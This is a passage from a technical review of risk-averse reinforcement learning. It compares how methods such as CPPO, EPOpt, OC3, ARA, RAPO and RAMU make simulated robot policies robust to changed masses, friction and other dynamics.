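Another weakness of exploration noise is that it largely cancels out over a long episode. The average of 1,000 independent disturbances has a standard deviation of only about $0.03\sigma$. Even in the tenth of episodes where the average is most unfavourable, it is about $0.06\sigma$, so training never contains anything like a constant push of size $\sigma$.

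### PPO with a CVaR constraint

The best-known experiment of this kind adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, the standard algorithm that also served as the risk-neutral baseline in the quadruped study. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, called the result CPPO. It maximises the average return on the condition that the worst episodes are good enough:

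$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) \ge b.$$

The algorithm turns the condition into a penalty. It keeps an estimate $\eta$ of the value at risk, and a weight $\lambda$ that grows while the CVaR is below $b$. In the policy update, an episode with return $R$ then counts as

$$R - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(\eta - R,\, 0).$$

If $\lambda/\alpha = 1$, an episode with a return 500 below $\eta$ counts as if its return were 1000 below $\eta$. Episodes with returns above $\eta$ count as usual, so CPPO still learns from its good episodes.

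The target $b$ changes during training. Ying and colleagues set it to the average return of the worst episodes in the previous round, using a larger share of episodes than the constraint does. For example, the worst tenth might have to do as well on average as the worst fifth did in the previous round. An unchanged policy can't meet this target as long as its returns vary, so training keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst episodes.

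Ying and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of five simulated robots. The table gives the average returns under the default parameters. The standard error of the lead comes from the spread between the ten policies.

| Task | CPPO | PPO | Lead of CPPO | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3514.7 | 3372.2 | 142.5 | 123 |
| HalfCheetah | 3680.5 | 3245.4 | 435.1 | 464 |
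| Walker2d | 3194.0 | 2946.3 | 247.7 | 362 |
| Swimmer | 182.5 | 122.0 | 60.5 | 15 |
| Hopper | 3144.6 | 2726.0 | 418.6 | 285 |

CPPO leads on all five tasks, but only the lead on Swimmer is large compared with its standard error. On Hopper, CPPO's consistency is more striking than its lead. The standard deviation between runs is 158 for CPPO and 886 for PPO, which suggests that some PPO runs went badly and few CPPO runs did.

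For the transfer test, the researchers changed the robot's mass in four of the tasks: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer and Hopper. Every method's returns fell as the mass moved away from its default in either direction. CPPO's returns were the highest, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper.

CPPO performed better at the changed masses, but this doesn't show that its return fell less when the mass changed. At the default mass, its return was already 50% higher on Swimmer and 15% higher on Hopper. A policy that starts with a higher return can stay ahead at every other mass even if its return falls just as fast, so better optimisation could also explain the result.

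A later experiment did not reproduce the lead at default parameters. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes CPPO and PPO among its baselines, with five runs each. Under default physics, CPPO scored lower than PPO on Hopper (2,596 against 2,999) and HalfCheetah (2,173 against 2,408), but higher on Walker2d (2,164 against 1,894). All three differences are smaller than their standard errors.

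The later comparison is less well matched than the original. Ying and colleagues built both methods on the same code, whereas the later experiment took CPPO from its inventors' code and PPO from a separate, well-tuned library. PPO's score differed between the two studies by more than 800 points on HalfCheetah and more than 1,000 on Walker2d, which is larger than any lead of CPPO over PPO. The later researchers also tested changes in mass, friction and gravity, and found plain PPO "surprisingly stable", probably because of the careful tuning.

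### A bound that ignores the size of the change

Ying and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect robustness. Let $V(s)$ be the average discounted return that a policy collects from state $s$ onwards in the training simulator, where each later reward counts $\gamma$ times the one before. The *value function range* $\hat V$ is the difference between the highest and lowest $V(s)$. If $J$ is the policy's average discounted return in the training simulator and $J'$ its return after the dynamics change from $P$ to $P'$, then

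$$|J - J'| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \max_{s,a} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\, P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\; \hat V.$$

The *total variation distance* $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to the same event. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The designer cannot control how much the dynamics will change, but can influence $\hat V$ through the policy. The argument for CPPO is that raising the value of the worst states narrows the range and so limits the loss.

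The bound is correct but useless in a deterministic simulator. Changing the hopper's mass from 3.53 to 3.54 changes its next posture, so the distance is 1, the same as if the mass doubled. The bound therefore gives the same limit for every change, though Ying and colleagues regard the larger losses at larger mass changes as consistent with it.

That limit is also too high to exclude anything. Suppose the reward per step lies between 0 and $w$, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Two discounted returns can then differ by at most $100w$, while the limit is $198\hat V$. The limit is informative only if $\hat V$, the difference in value between the best and worst states, is below about half of $w$. The difference is much larger for a hopper, because a stable posture leads to many more steps of reward than a posture just before a fall.

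A more useful result follows from an exact formula in the same paper. If the next state is $f(s,a)$ before the change and $f'(s,a)$ after it, the formula becomes

$$J' - J = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(f'(s,a)) - V(f(s,a))\big],$$

where the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the changed simulator, with earlier steps weighted more. If the change moves each next state by at most $d$, and $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the loss is at most $\gamma L d/(1-\gamma)$. This limit does shrink as the mass change gets smaller. It depends on how *steeply* the value falls between neighbouring states rather than on the overall range. A hopper that keeps well away from postures in which it could fall may have a flatter value function where it matters, but the CVaR constraint does not target the slope directly.

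CVaR is also only loosely related to the range of $V$. Ying and colleagues replace the lowest value of any state with the CVaR of $V$ over *starting* states, which the CVaR of returns never exceeds. The starting postures are all close to normal, so their values are a poor guide to the value of a state in which the robot is about to fall. Raising the lowest values also doesn't narrow the range if the highest values rise as much.

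A policy's return can vary little across simulator settings because it is low in all of them. In the mass test, the two weakest methods looked robust in this sense. One was the basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a training return of 888 on Hopper, and the other was an older CVaR-based algorithm, with 1,039. Ying and colleagues attribute both flat curves to the methods' low value function range. These policies had little return to lose, so whether they count as robust depends on whether one measures absolute or relative loss. The flat curve of the policy-gradient algorithm, which is risk-neutral, also shows that a policy can be insensitive to mass without risk aversion.

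### Cart Pole and Acrobot with changed lengths

Two smaller control problems give the risk measure a clearer test, because the researchers looked at bad outcomes as well as averages. In Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole and earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. In Acrobot, a motor at the joint between two links has to swing the free end up. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, trained policies for entropic risk at one length and tested them at others. In Cart Pole, they trained with a pole length of 0.5 and tested lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. In Acrobot, they trained with a first link of length 1.0 and tested lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. For each method, they used ten training runs with different seeds and 1,000 test episodes.

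One of the paper's two algorithms is a risk-sensitive version of REINFORCE, a basic method that makes each action more or less likely according to the discounted reward $R_t$ collected after it. The new version replaces $R_t$ with $\frac{1}{\beta}e^{\beta R_t}$. At $\beta = -0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a Cart Pole action five steps before the end of an episode gets a weight of −6.1, and an action 50 steps before the end gets −0.19. A negative weight makes the action less likely, so the policy learns mostly from what it did just before the pole fell. The other algorithm, an actor-critic method, also learns to predict the exponential of future reward and can update the policy at every step.

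At the training length, the average returns of the risk-neutral and risk-sensitive policies did not differ significantly. In Cart Pole, the worst tenth of the risk-neutral REINFORCE returns became much worse as the pole length moved away from 0.5, while the policies with negative $\beta$ stayed stable over a wider range of lengths. The actor-critic results were similar, and all the tested negative values of $\beta$ close to zero gave fairly stable behaviour. On Acrobot, the actor-critic version helped only for small changes. Noorani and colleagues plot the results at changed lengths as curves, which makes it hard to compare the size of the advantage with other studies.

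The methods had similar average performance in training, so this is better evidence than a comparison in which one method starts ahead. However, the risk-neutral actor-critic policy needed 5,000 training episodes to reach the performance that the risk-sensitive one reached in 2,000. Also, if one of ten training runs produces a poor policy, its episodes can fill the whole worst tenth, and the result then depends on how reliably the method trains as well as how well a typical policy transfers.

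Risk-seeking policies, trained with a positive $\beta$, also coped better with changed lengths than the risk-neutral ones, though less well than the risk-averse ones. Risk aversion cannot explain that improvement, but Noorani and colleagues suggest that the exponential weighting can speed up learning under some settings, whatever the sign of $\beta$. Comparing negative with positive $\beta$ therefore gives better evidence that risk aversion helps than comparing negative $\beta$ with zero.

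They also prove an upper bound on the probability of a low return after the dynamics change, assuming that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new trajectory distributions is below a fixed number. In Cart Pole, changing the pole length makes this divergence infinite, so the theory again does not cover the measured advantage.

### How much risk aversion works best

The best level of risk aversion differed across the early experiments. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies at several CVaR levels on three walking and running tasks, then added random noise to the actions at test time. Each test used five seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed.

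On BipedalWalker, all risk-averse policies beat the risk-neutral one at every noise level. On HalfCheetah, the best policy was only slightly risk-averse, with $\alpha = 0.9$, which excludes the best tenth of returns. On Walker2d, $\alpha = 0.5$ gave the most robust policy. These two policies were already ahead without added noise. The physical parameters stayed the same throughout, so the study is evidence about imperfect motors rather than changed masses or friction.

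In the method of Singh and colleagues, a neural network, the *critic*, produces 51 samples of the return that should follow each state and action if the policy acts without exploration noise from then on. The policy maximises the average of the lowest samples. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d the physics isn't random either, so the true return is a single number. A perfect critic would produce 51 equal samples, and $\alpha$ would make no difference. Any effect of $\alpha$ on these two tasks must therefore come from errors in the critic. BipedalWalker generates new uneven ground for every episode, so the true return does vary, and it is also the task on which every risk-averse level helped.

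Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, varied the mass from half to twice its training value. Their policies maximise the average return minus a multiple of its standard deviation. They also trained the same algorithm with a multiple of zero, which gives a more closely matched comparison than CPPO against PPO. A multiple of 5 worked well on Hopper and about 2 on Walker2d, while too strong a penalty lowered the average return on HalfCheetah.

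On Hopper and Walker2d, the penalty also raised average performance and made training more stable, which Clavier and colleagues describe as surprising and unexplained. For robustness, they claim that a good multiple exists for each task, but a designer who doesn't know the test mass can't choose it by looking at results under changed masses. The best of several noisy curves also tends to look better than it would in a new test. A fair test would use one set of changes to choose the strength of risk aversion and another to measure the results.

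### A simulator with its own randomness

Training risk-averse policies in one fixed simulator is more promising when the simulator includes random events. In *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024) studied a grid world that represents problems such as managing stock or dispatching vehicles. The pattern of random events in such problems can change, for example when people travel less during a pandemic. The researchers trained an entropic-risk version of soft actor-critic, a common algorithm, and compared it with the risk-neutral version. The risk-averse policies were more robust to changed patterns and did no worse on the original one.

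This setting is closer to the example of the delivery robot whose road is blocked more often than before, which is the kind of change the theory covers. A positive result here does not apply to a heavier hopper.

Enders and colleagues also tested entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions random during training. It gave better robustness than risk aversion but worse performance on the original pattern. Risk aversion had the higher weighted average of the two scores when the original pattern had a weight of at least 37%. The robustness gain from entropy regularisation fits the ledge example, where more noise in training widened the margin even for a policy that maximised the average return. A study of risk aversion therefore has to keep exploration noise equal between methods, or at least report it.

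### What a single-simulator experiment can establish

This design can show that a policy copes better with a changed parameter even though its designer never specified which parameter would change. The matched risk-neutral policy should have a similar return at the default parameters, so that the benefit can be attributed to risk aversion. Training length can also affect transfer. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, doubling the training of TRPO, an older relative of PPO, made its hopper cope worse with changed physics, probably because the policy had adapted too closely to the default simulator.

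A more direct check would remove the spread by fixing the starting posture and the policy's random actions. Any advantage that remained would have to come from the algorithm. Researchers could then gradually increase the exploration noise and see whether the advantage grows, as it does on the ledge. The papers on the experiments above don't report this test.

Testing a policy with changes to one parameter also doesn't show how it handles changes to others. In a 2026 study of the Walker2d robot, Kim and Sreenath varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength separately, each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its default in steps of 0.1. They used five seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. Running such a sweep on a risk-averse policy and its risk-neutral counterpart would show whether caution learned from exploration noise helps with friction as well as mass. It could not show whether including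 those changes in training would have worked better.

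## Experiments that train across a range of simulator parameters

A designer who expects the torso mass to change can vary it in training, so that the risk measure covers that change. Varying the mass also helps a risk-neutral policy, so the useful comparison is with a risk-neutral policy trained with domain randomisation over the same range.

### How EPOpt works

EPOpt, the method of Rajeswaran and colleagues, makes this comparison easy because domain randomisation is a special case of it. One round of training has four steps:

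1. Draw 240 sets of parameter values from the training distribution.
2. Run one episode with the current policy in each of the 240 simulators.
3. Rank the episodes by return and keep only the worst share $\alpha$ (the paper's own symbol is $\epsilon$).
4. Update the policy on the episodes that remain.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, EPOpt keeps only the worst 24 of 240 episodes. It updates the policy with TRPO, which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than a baseline predicted. EPOpt fits this baseline to those 24 episodes alone, so an action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than usual for a bad episode. At $\alpha = 1$, EPOpt keeps every episode and is ordinary domain randomisation.

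The table gives the bell curves for the hopper's four varied parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Centre of the bell curve | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The policy doesn't observe these values, so the same rule for choosing torques has to work for all of them. To compare risk levels, the researchers trained each policy for 200 rounds, or 48,000 episodes. The first 100 rounds used $\alpha = 1$ as a warm-up.

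### Bad parameters or bad luck

EPOpt's stated objective ranks simulators by average return, but step 3 ranks single episodes, whose returns also depend on luck. Suppose that differences in parameters change the return with a standard deviation of 300, that luck changes it with a standard deviation of 400, and that the two effects are independent and normally distributed. The returns of single episodes then have a standard deviation of 500, and the worst tenth lie on average 877 points below the overall average. Bad parameters account for 316 of those points and bad luck for 561.

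If the program instead ran 16 episodes in every simulator and ranked them by average score, the standard deviation due to luck would fall to 100. The worst tenth of simulators would score about 555 below average, and bad parameters would account for about 500 of that. This version would match the stated objective much better, but it would need 16 times as many episodes.

Luck probably mattered less for the hopper than in this example. Rajeswaran and colleagues also ran repeated episodes in the same simulator, where returns varied with the starting position. For the policy with $\alpha = 0.1$, the 10th percentile of these returns was almost equal to their average. Most of the finished policy's bad episodes therefore came from bad parameters. Luck may have played a larger part early in training, when the policy was still poor.

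Ranking single episodes also makes EPOpt more cautious than its stated objective. The CVaR of all episodes pooled together is never higher than the CVaR of the simulators' average returns, because averaging within a simulator offsets its worst episodes with better ones. For the road with chance blockages, the pooled value was 5 and the value from averages was 9. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertainty, proves a related result: the worst outcomes over all contexts together are on average at least as bad as the worst outcomes within each context. It recommends the pooled measure for a decision-maker who faces a stream of cases, such as a company that runs a thousand robots of different masses. The owner of one robot doesn't face such a stream, because a single robot's mass is the same in every episode.

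*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) still ranks simulators, ordering tasks by their individual risk. It measures robustness by the average result on the hardest 10% of tasks.

### Separating varied training from risk aversion

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the hopper policies on a grid of parameter values. They say a return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. The last column of the table, derived from the percentiles they report, therefore roughly indicates how often the hopper failed.

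| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median | Share of returns below 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 | 50–75% |
| Full range, $\alpha = 1$ | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 | 25–50% |
| Full range, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 | 25–50% |
| Full range, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 | 10–25% |
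| Full range, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 | 5–10% |
| Full range, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 | 5–10% |

Training a risk-neutral policy on the full range of simulators instead of just one raised the mean return from 1,710 to 3,224 and the 10th percentile from 414 to 1,354. Making the policy risk-averse by lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 then raised the 10th percentile to 2,848, but reduced the mean by 5% to 3,063. The risk-averse policy therefore transferred slightly worse than the risk-neutral one when measured by average return, but much better when measured by how often the hopper fails.

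The benefit did not grow steadily as $\alpha$ fell. Training on the worst half of episodes ($\alpha = 0.5$) gave a lower 10th percentile than training on all of them ($\alpha = 1$). Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.05 improved only the 5th percentile, and the other statistics in the table stayed about the same or got worse. Each update at $\alpha = 0.05$ used only 12 episodes, which may have made learning less reliable. The reported figures don't include the variation between training runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

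The test grid may also have favoured risk aversion. In training, only about 14% of draws had a torso mass below 4 or above 8, but those masses make up a third of the range on an evenly spaced grid from 3 to 9. The share of extreme masses would then be more than twice as high in the test as in training, and CVaR protects against this kind of change in probabilities. A test on fresh draws from the training distribution would probably have shown a smaller benefit.

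All of this is mostly evidence about interpolation, because the test parameters lay largely within the ranges used in training.

### Changes that the training range leaves out

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested a change that training had not included. They fixed the torso mass at 6, varied the other three parameters as before, and trained a policy at $\alpha = 0.1$. The policy worked across a broad range of masses, though not as well as one trained with varied mass. They also compared it with a policy trained in a single simulator, but not with one trained at $\alpha = 1$ on the same three varied parameters. Training with varied friction, damping and inertia could therefore have prepared the hopper for a different mass without any risk aversion.

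*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, a later study of a four-legged robot, comes closer to the missing comparison because all its policies, including the risk-neutral PPO policy, trained with the same domain randomisation. The simulator varied the joint gain (how strongly a joint motor corrects errors in position) between 22 and 27 and the joint damping between 0.3 and 0.7, and added noise to the sensor readings. The researchers trained ten policies at each risk level and ran each in 1,000 parallel simulations.

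When joint commands arrived 0.05 seconds late, the policy with $\alpha = 0.05$ achieved nearly twice PPO's average return and nearly twice its CVaR, although training had not included delays. It had a similar lead when the velocity readings drifted. The risk-averse policies also used a penalty term that PPO lacks, which could explain part of the lead. But the term's presence can't explain why, among the risk-averse policies, a lower $\alpha$ gave better results in these two tests.

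Joint gain was the only physical parameter that varied in both training and testing. The test range, 10 to 50, was far wider than the training range, and PPO did best of the methods compared. The researchers count this test among the conditions closest to training. Risk aversion therefore helped most with some changes that were absent from training, but didn't help when a parameter that had varied in training was given a wider range. This is a single study, but it suggests that risk aversion could be part of the reason for EPOpt's result at unfamiliar masses after all.

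### A CVaR constraint with options

EPOpt at $\alpha = 0.1$ discards the nine tenths of its episodes with the highest returns. Another approach is to maximise the average return subject to a limit on CVaR, as CPPO does in a single simulator. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to varied simulator parameters. Its policies consist of *options*, which are sub-policies for parts of a task, such as walking or jumping, and a rule for switching between them.

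They compared their method, OC3, with three others that use the same basic algorithm:

- SoftRobust maximises the average return over all parameter values, like domain randomisation.
- WorstCase assumes the worst parameter values at every step.
- EOOpt-0.1 is a version of EPOpt with $\alpha = 0.1$.

The tasks were HalfCheetah, Walker2d and one in which a hopper has to get past a slippery box. Each task had one version in which parameters followed bell curves and another in which each parameter took one value with probability 0.9 and a second value with probability 0.1. For example, HalfCheetah's torso mass was usually 1 but sometimes 13.

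For each version, the researchers took the best CVaR that any of the other three methods had reached and made it the target for OC3. They trained OC3 with 36 seeds:

| Task | Parameter values | Target for CVaR at level 0.1 | OC3 runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Bell curves | 106.1 | 36 of 36 |
| Walker2d | Bell curves | 1,169.9 | 35 of 36 |
| Hopper with box | Bell curves | 441.3 | 35 of 36 |
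| HalfCheetah | Common and rare | −214.9 | 36 of 36 |
| Walker2d | Common and rare | 905.1 | 35 of 36 |
| Hopper with box | Common and rare | 331.7 | 36 of 36 |

OC3 did better than SoftRobust in the worst tenth of episodes and had higher average returns than WorstCase and EOOpt-0.1. Hiraoka and colleagues don't claim that it had higher average returns than SoftRobust.

EOOpt-0.1 is trained to maximize CVaR directly, so with perfect training no other method could beat it on that measure. OC3 beat or matched it everywhere, so EOOpt-0.1 failed to find the best policy for its own objective. This may be because it learns only from bad episodes and its published pseudocode has no warm-up. A weak result for an EPOpt-style method may therefore reflect poor training rather than a problem with CVaR as an objective.

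In the task where a hopper must get past a box, the ground friction was usually 2.0 and occasionally 0.1. SoftRobust's hopper leaned far forward and easily jumped over the box at normal friction, but slipped and fell at 0.1. The hopper trained with OC3, the risk-averse method, kept its torso upright. It landed on the box and slid across at normal friction, and stopped in front of the box at low friction. Stopping gives a better return than falling, but the hopper doesn't complete the task, so a measure such as the share of episodes in which it passes the box would show no benefit from stopping.

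Hiraoka and colleagues then tested OC3 and SoftRobust outside the training range by replacing the bell curves with uniform distributions and widening the range around its midpoint. OC3 performed better than SoftRobust when the range was wide. Both methods had trained on the same distribution, so this is better evidence about extrapolation than EPOpt's test with an unfamiliar mass. However, the wider ranges can include impossible values, which the researchers replaced with 0.0001. For example, widening HalfCheetah's mass range of 1 to 13 by half gives −2 to 16, so a ninth of the tests use a torso that weighs almost nothing. Part of OC3's advantage could come from these extreme cases rather than from moderately heavier or lighter robots.

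### No fixed risk level works best everywhere

EPOpt and OC3 both require the designer to choose $\alpha$ before training. Schubert, Eimer and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy adjust it at every step instead. Their method, ARA, becomes more cautious in unfamiliar states. To measure familiarity, it uses a neural network with fixed random weights and trains another network to predict its output. The prediction error $u$ is small in states that resemble those seen in training and large in new ones. ARA then sets

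$$\alpha = e^{-u}.$$

In a fully familiar state, $u$ is near 0 and the policy is almost risk-neutral. An error of 1 gives $\alpha = 0.37$, and an error of 2.3 gives $\alpha = 0.1$.

Schubert and colleagues tested ARA on a simulated ant and a simulated hopper. In each episode, foot friction and torso mass differed from their defaults by up to 20%. The policy didn't observe either value, so the same action in the same state could lead to different returns in different episodes, which gave the critic real differences in return to learn.

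The comparison included a risk-neutral policy and three fixed risk levels, with five training runs each. Among the fixed levels, $\alpha = 0.25$ did best on the ant and $\alpha = 0.75$ did worst, while on the hopper the order was reversed. ARA beat all the others on the ant by at least 14%. On the hopper it matched $\alpha = 0.75$ and finished only slightly ahead of the risk-neutral policy, but it learned three times as fast.

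The degree of caution alone doesn't easily explain the ant results. The risk-neutral policy did about as well as $\alpha = 0.5$ and slightly worse than $\alpha = 0.25$, but $\alpha = 0.75$ reached only about 60% of ARA's return. If caution decided the outcome, $\alpha = 0.75$ should have landed between $\alpha = 0.5$ and the risk-neutral policy. With only five runs, one or two failed runs could have lowered its result. The researchers evaluated the policies under the same variation as in training, so the experiment doesn't test extrapolation.

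They also used a small grid world to argue that a user can't pick the right level in advance. An agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava while wind blows it off course. The researchers computed the agent's values for one light wind, applied CVaR at levels in steps of 0.1, and ran 100 episodes per level in other winds. Depending on the level, the failure rate ranged from 22% to 33% in one new wind direction and from 34% to 49% in another, gaps of 11 and 15 percentage points. Chance alone would produce gaps of about 14 and 15 points if ten levels were equally good and their episodes independent, so the grid world provides little evidence that the level mattered.

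The stronger evidence against a single best level of risk aversion comes from the four-legged robot. Its best level differed between test environments, even with ten training runs per level.

### Reweighting simulators instead of discarding episodes

A more recent method keeps all the simulators but gives the difficult ones more weight. Kim and Sreenath call it RAPO. It works with a fixed collection of simulators that have different parameters. To score simulator $k$, it takes states and actions from training, simulates one step from each, and lets the critic estimate the value of the states that follow. The average of these estimates is the score $h_k$. The new weight of the simulator is

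$$w_k \propto w_k^0\, e^{-b h_k},$$

where $w_k^0$ is its original weight. A simulator that scores 1 lower than another thus has its weight raised by a factor of $e^b$ relative to the other. RAPO chooses $b$ so that the new weights differ from the old ones by a set Kullback-Leibler divergence.

This is the exponential weighting of entropic risk, applied to simulators rather than episodes. Because each score is an average over many states, a single unlucky episode barely affects it. A weakness is that the score is computed only one step ahead. A heavier body changes the next posture only slightly, so the score depends on whether the critic's value for that posture reflects the fall it will lead to later.

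Kim and Sreenath trained the Walker2d robot with parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their default values and tested it from 0.5 to 1.5 times, so the tests outside the training range measured extrapolation. They also trained an otherwise identical version without reweighting, which drew simulators with their original weights. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the two versions performed about equally well. Further from the default, both inside and outside the training range, the version with reweighting kept its return while the other lost performance.

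This comparison isolates aversion to bad parameters better than most, but not completely. Both versions contained a network that made the policy pessimistic about the next state, so the control was not risk-neutral. When the researchers removed that network as well, they were left with PPO with domain randomisation, and its return fell most steeply outside the training range. The difference between this version and the full method reflects the combined effect of both components.

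### When focusing on the worst simulators backfires

Caution about parameters can also stop a robot from doing its task. In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a small ball that has to push a T-shaped block into position. A planner controlled the ball, rather than a trained policy. At every step, the planner proposed 128 short plans, simulated each one in up to 64 versions of the world with different friction, mass and motor strength, and chose the plan with the best score. It used the same versions for every plan, so no plan scored worse just because it was tested in harder ones.

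The researchers scored the plans by their average, worst or best cost across these worlds, then carried out the chosen plan in one more world drawn from the same distribution. Over 20 trials, scoring by the worst cost generally did worst, and scoring by the best cost did best or nearly best. The cautious planner, which used the worst cost, often stalled without moving the block.

An example from the paper shows why. Suppose plan A has costs of 1, 8 and 9 in three worlds because it makes good contact with the block in only one of them, while plan B costs 4 in all three. A planner that minimizes the worst-case cost picks B, and so does one that minimizes the average cost. But A might move the block, after which the planner could replan, and the worst-case score doesn't account for that.

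Adding more worlds made the cautious planner perform worse. The worst of 64 worlds is a harsher standard than the worst of 4. If the worlds are equally likely, it corresponds to CVaR at a level of 1/64 instead of 1/4. Esteban and colleagues call their study extremely preliminary and leave open whether trained policies show the same effect. A policy that learns by trial and error faces a similar problem, because it also has to discover useful contact before it can make that contact reliable.

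The choice of training range also matters more for a risk-averse method than for domain randomisation. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that very broad domain randomisation can make a policy overly conservative even on the nominal robot, and that implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong behaviour. Suppose the ground in a tenth of the simulators is so slippery that no policy could walk on it. Domain randomisation would still take nine tenths of its episodes from the other simulators, but EPOpt at $\alpha = 0.1$ would update almost entirely on the slippery ones and learn little about cases where the robot could improve. The HalfCheetah experiment with common and rare values may have come close to this, since none of the three comparison methods achieved a positive return in its worst tenth of episodes.

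## Experiments with learned or artificially perturbed models

To train across many simulators, designers need a simulator whose masses and friction they can change. Some projects have only one environment, such as a physical machine, or only recorded data. Designers can still build a set of models that might describe the test environment and train the policy to do well under the unfavorable ones. This prepares a robot for a heavier torso only if some of those models behave roughly like a robot with a heavier torso.

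### Distorting recorded movements

The method of Queeney and Benosman, RAMU, needs data from a single training environment. It assumes a probability distribution $\mu_{s,a}$ over possible transition models for each state $s$ and action $a$, and applies a risk measure $\rho$ to that distribution at every step. The value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\rho_{P \sim \mu_{s,a}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big),$$

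where $r$ is the reward and $a'$ is the policy's next action. The inner average removes chance variation, so the method is averse only to bad models. A second value function does the same for a safety cost, with extra weight on the models that lead to high costs. The policy maximises the first value while keeping the second within a budget $B$.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a *distributionally robust* problem, in which the policy maximises its average return under the least favourable distribution over models:

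$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}\big[J_P(\pi)\big].$$

Here $J_P(\pi)$ is the average discounted return under model $P$, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the reweightings of $\mu$ that the risk measure allows. The safety cost must stay within $B$ under its own worst-case distribution. The proof applies the dual form of the risk measure to models instead of outcomes, separately for each state and action. It also follows that each update shrinks the gap between any two value estimates by a factor of $\gamma$, so standard value learning works without training an adversary.

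For each recorded transition, the implementation creates five next states with the 20% distortions described earlier. It adds the reward to the critic's discounted value prediction for each state, then sorts the five results. The main experiments use a risk measure called the *Wang transform*, which weights the results by rank. With the settings used, the weights from worst to best are 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. Equal weights would make the method risk-neutral. The robot never has to visit the distorted states, because only the critic evaluates them.

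The theorem covers only reweightings of these distortions. A coordinate that stands still in the training environment also stands still in every distorted version, and one that moves forwards never moves backwards. A longer torso could make a still coordinate move, reverse a coordinate's direction, or change a movement by more than 20%, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the physical changes in the experiments.

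### Return and safety in changed environments

Queeney and Benosman tested RAMU on five tasks from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems with safety rules. Three robots had to swing up a pole, walk or run. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a step cost 1 if, for example, a joint moved too fast. A policy counted as safe if its total cost averaged at most 100. The researchers trained five policies per task and method, and then changed one parameter for each robot:

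| Robot | Changed parameter | Training value | Test range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | Pole length | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Two-legged walker | Torso length | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Four-legged robot | Torso density | 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 |

The next table combines the results across all tasks and test environments. Reward and cost are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which used the same policy updates but did not distort the next states.

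| Method | Safe policies | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, risk-neutral | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, risk-averse | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Most of RAMU's benefit came from distorting the next states, not from risk aversion. The distortion raised the share of safe policies by 23 percentage points even in the risk-neutral version, and risk aversion added another 6. Risk aversion accounted for 3 of the 8 points of extra reward and about a third of the reduction in cost. The risk-neutral version probably worked because some distorted states lie beyond the safety limit when the real state is just inside it. Their high costs raise the average, so the policy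 learns to stay further from the limit.

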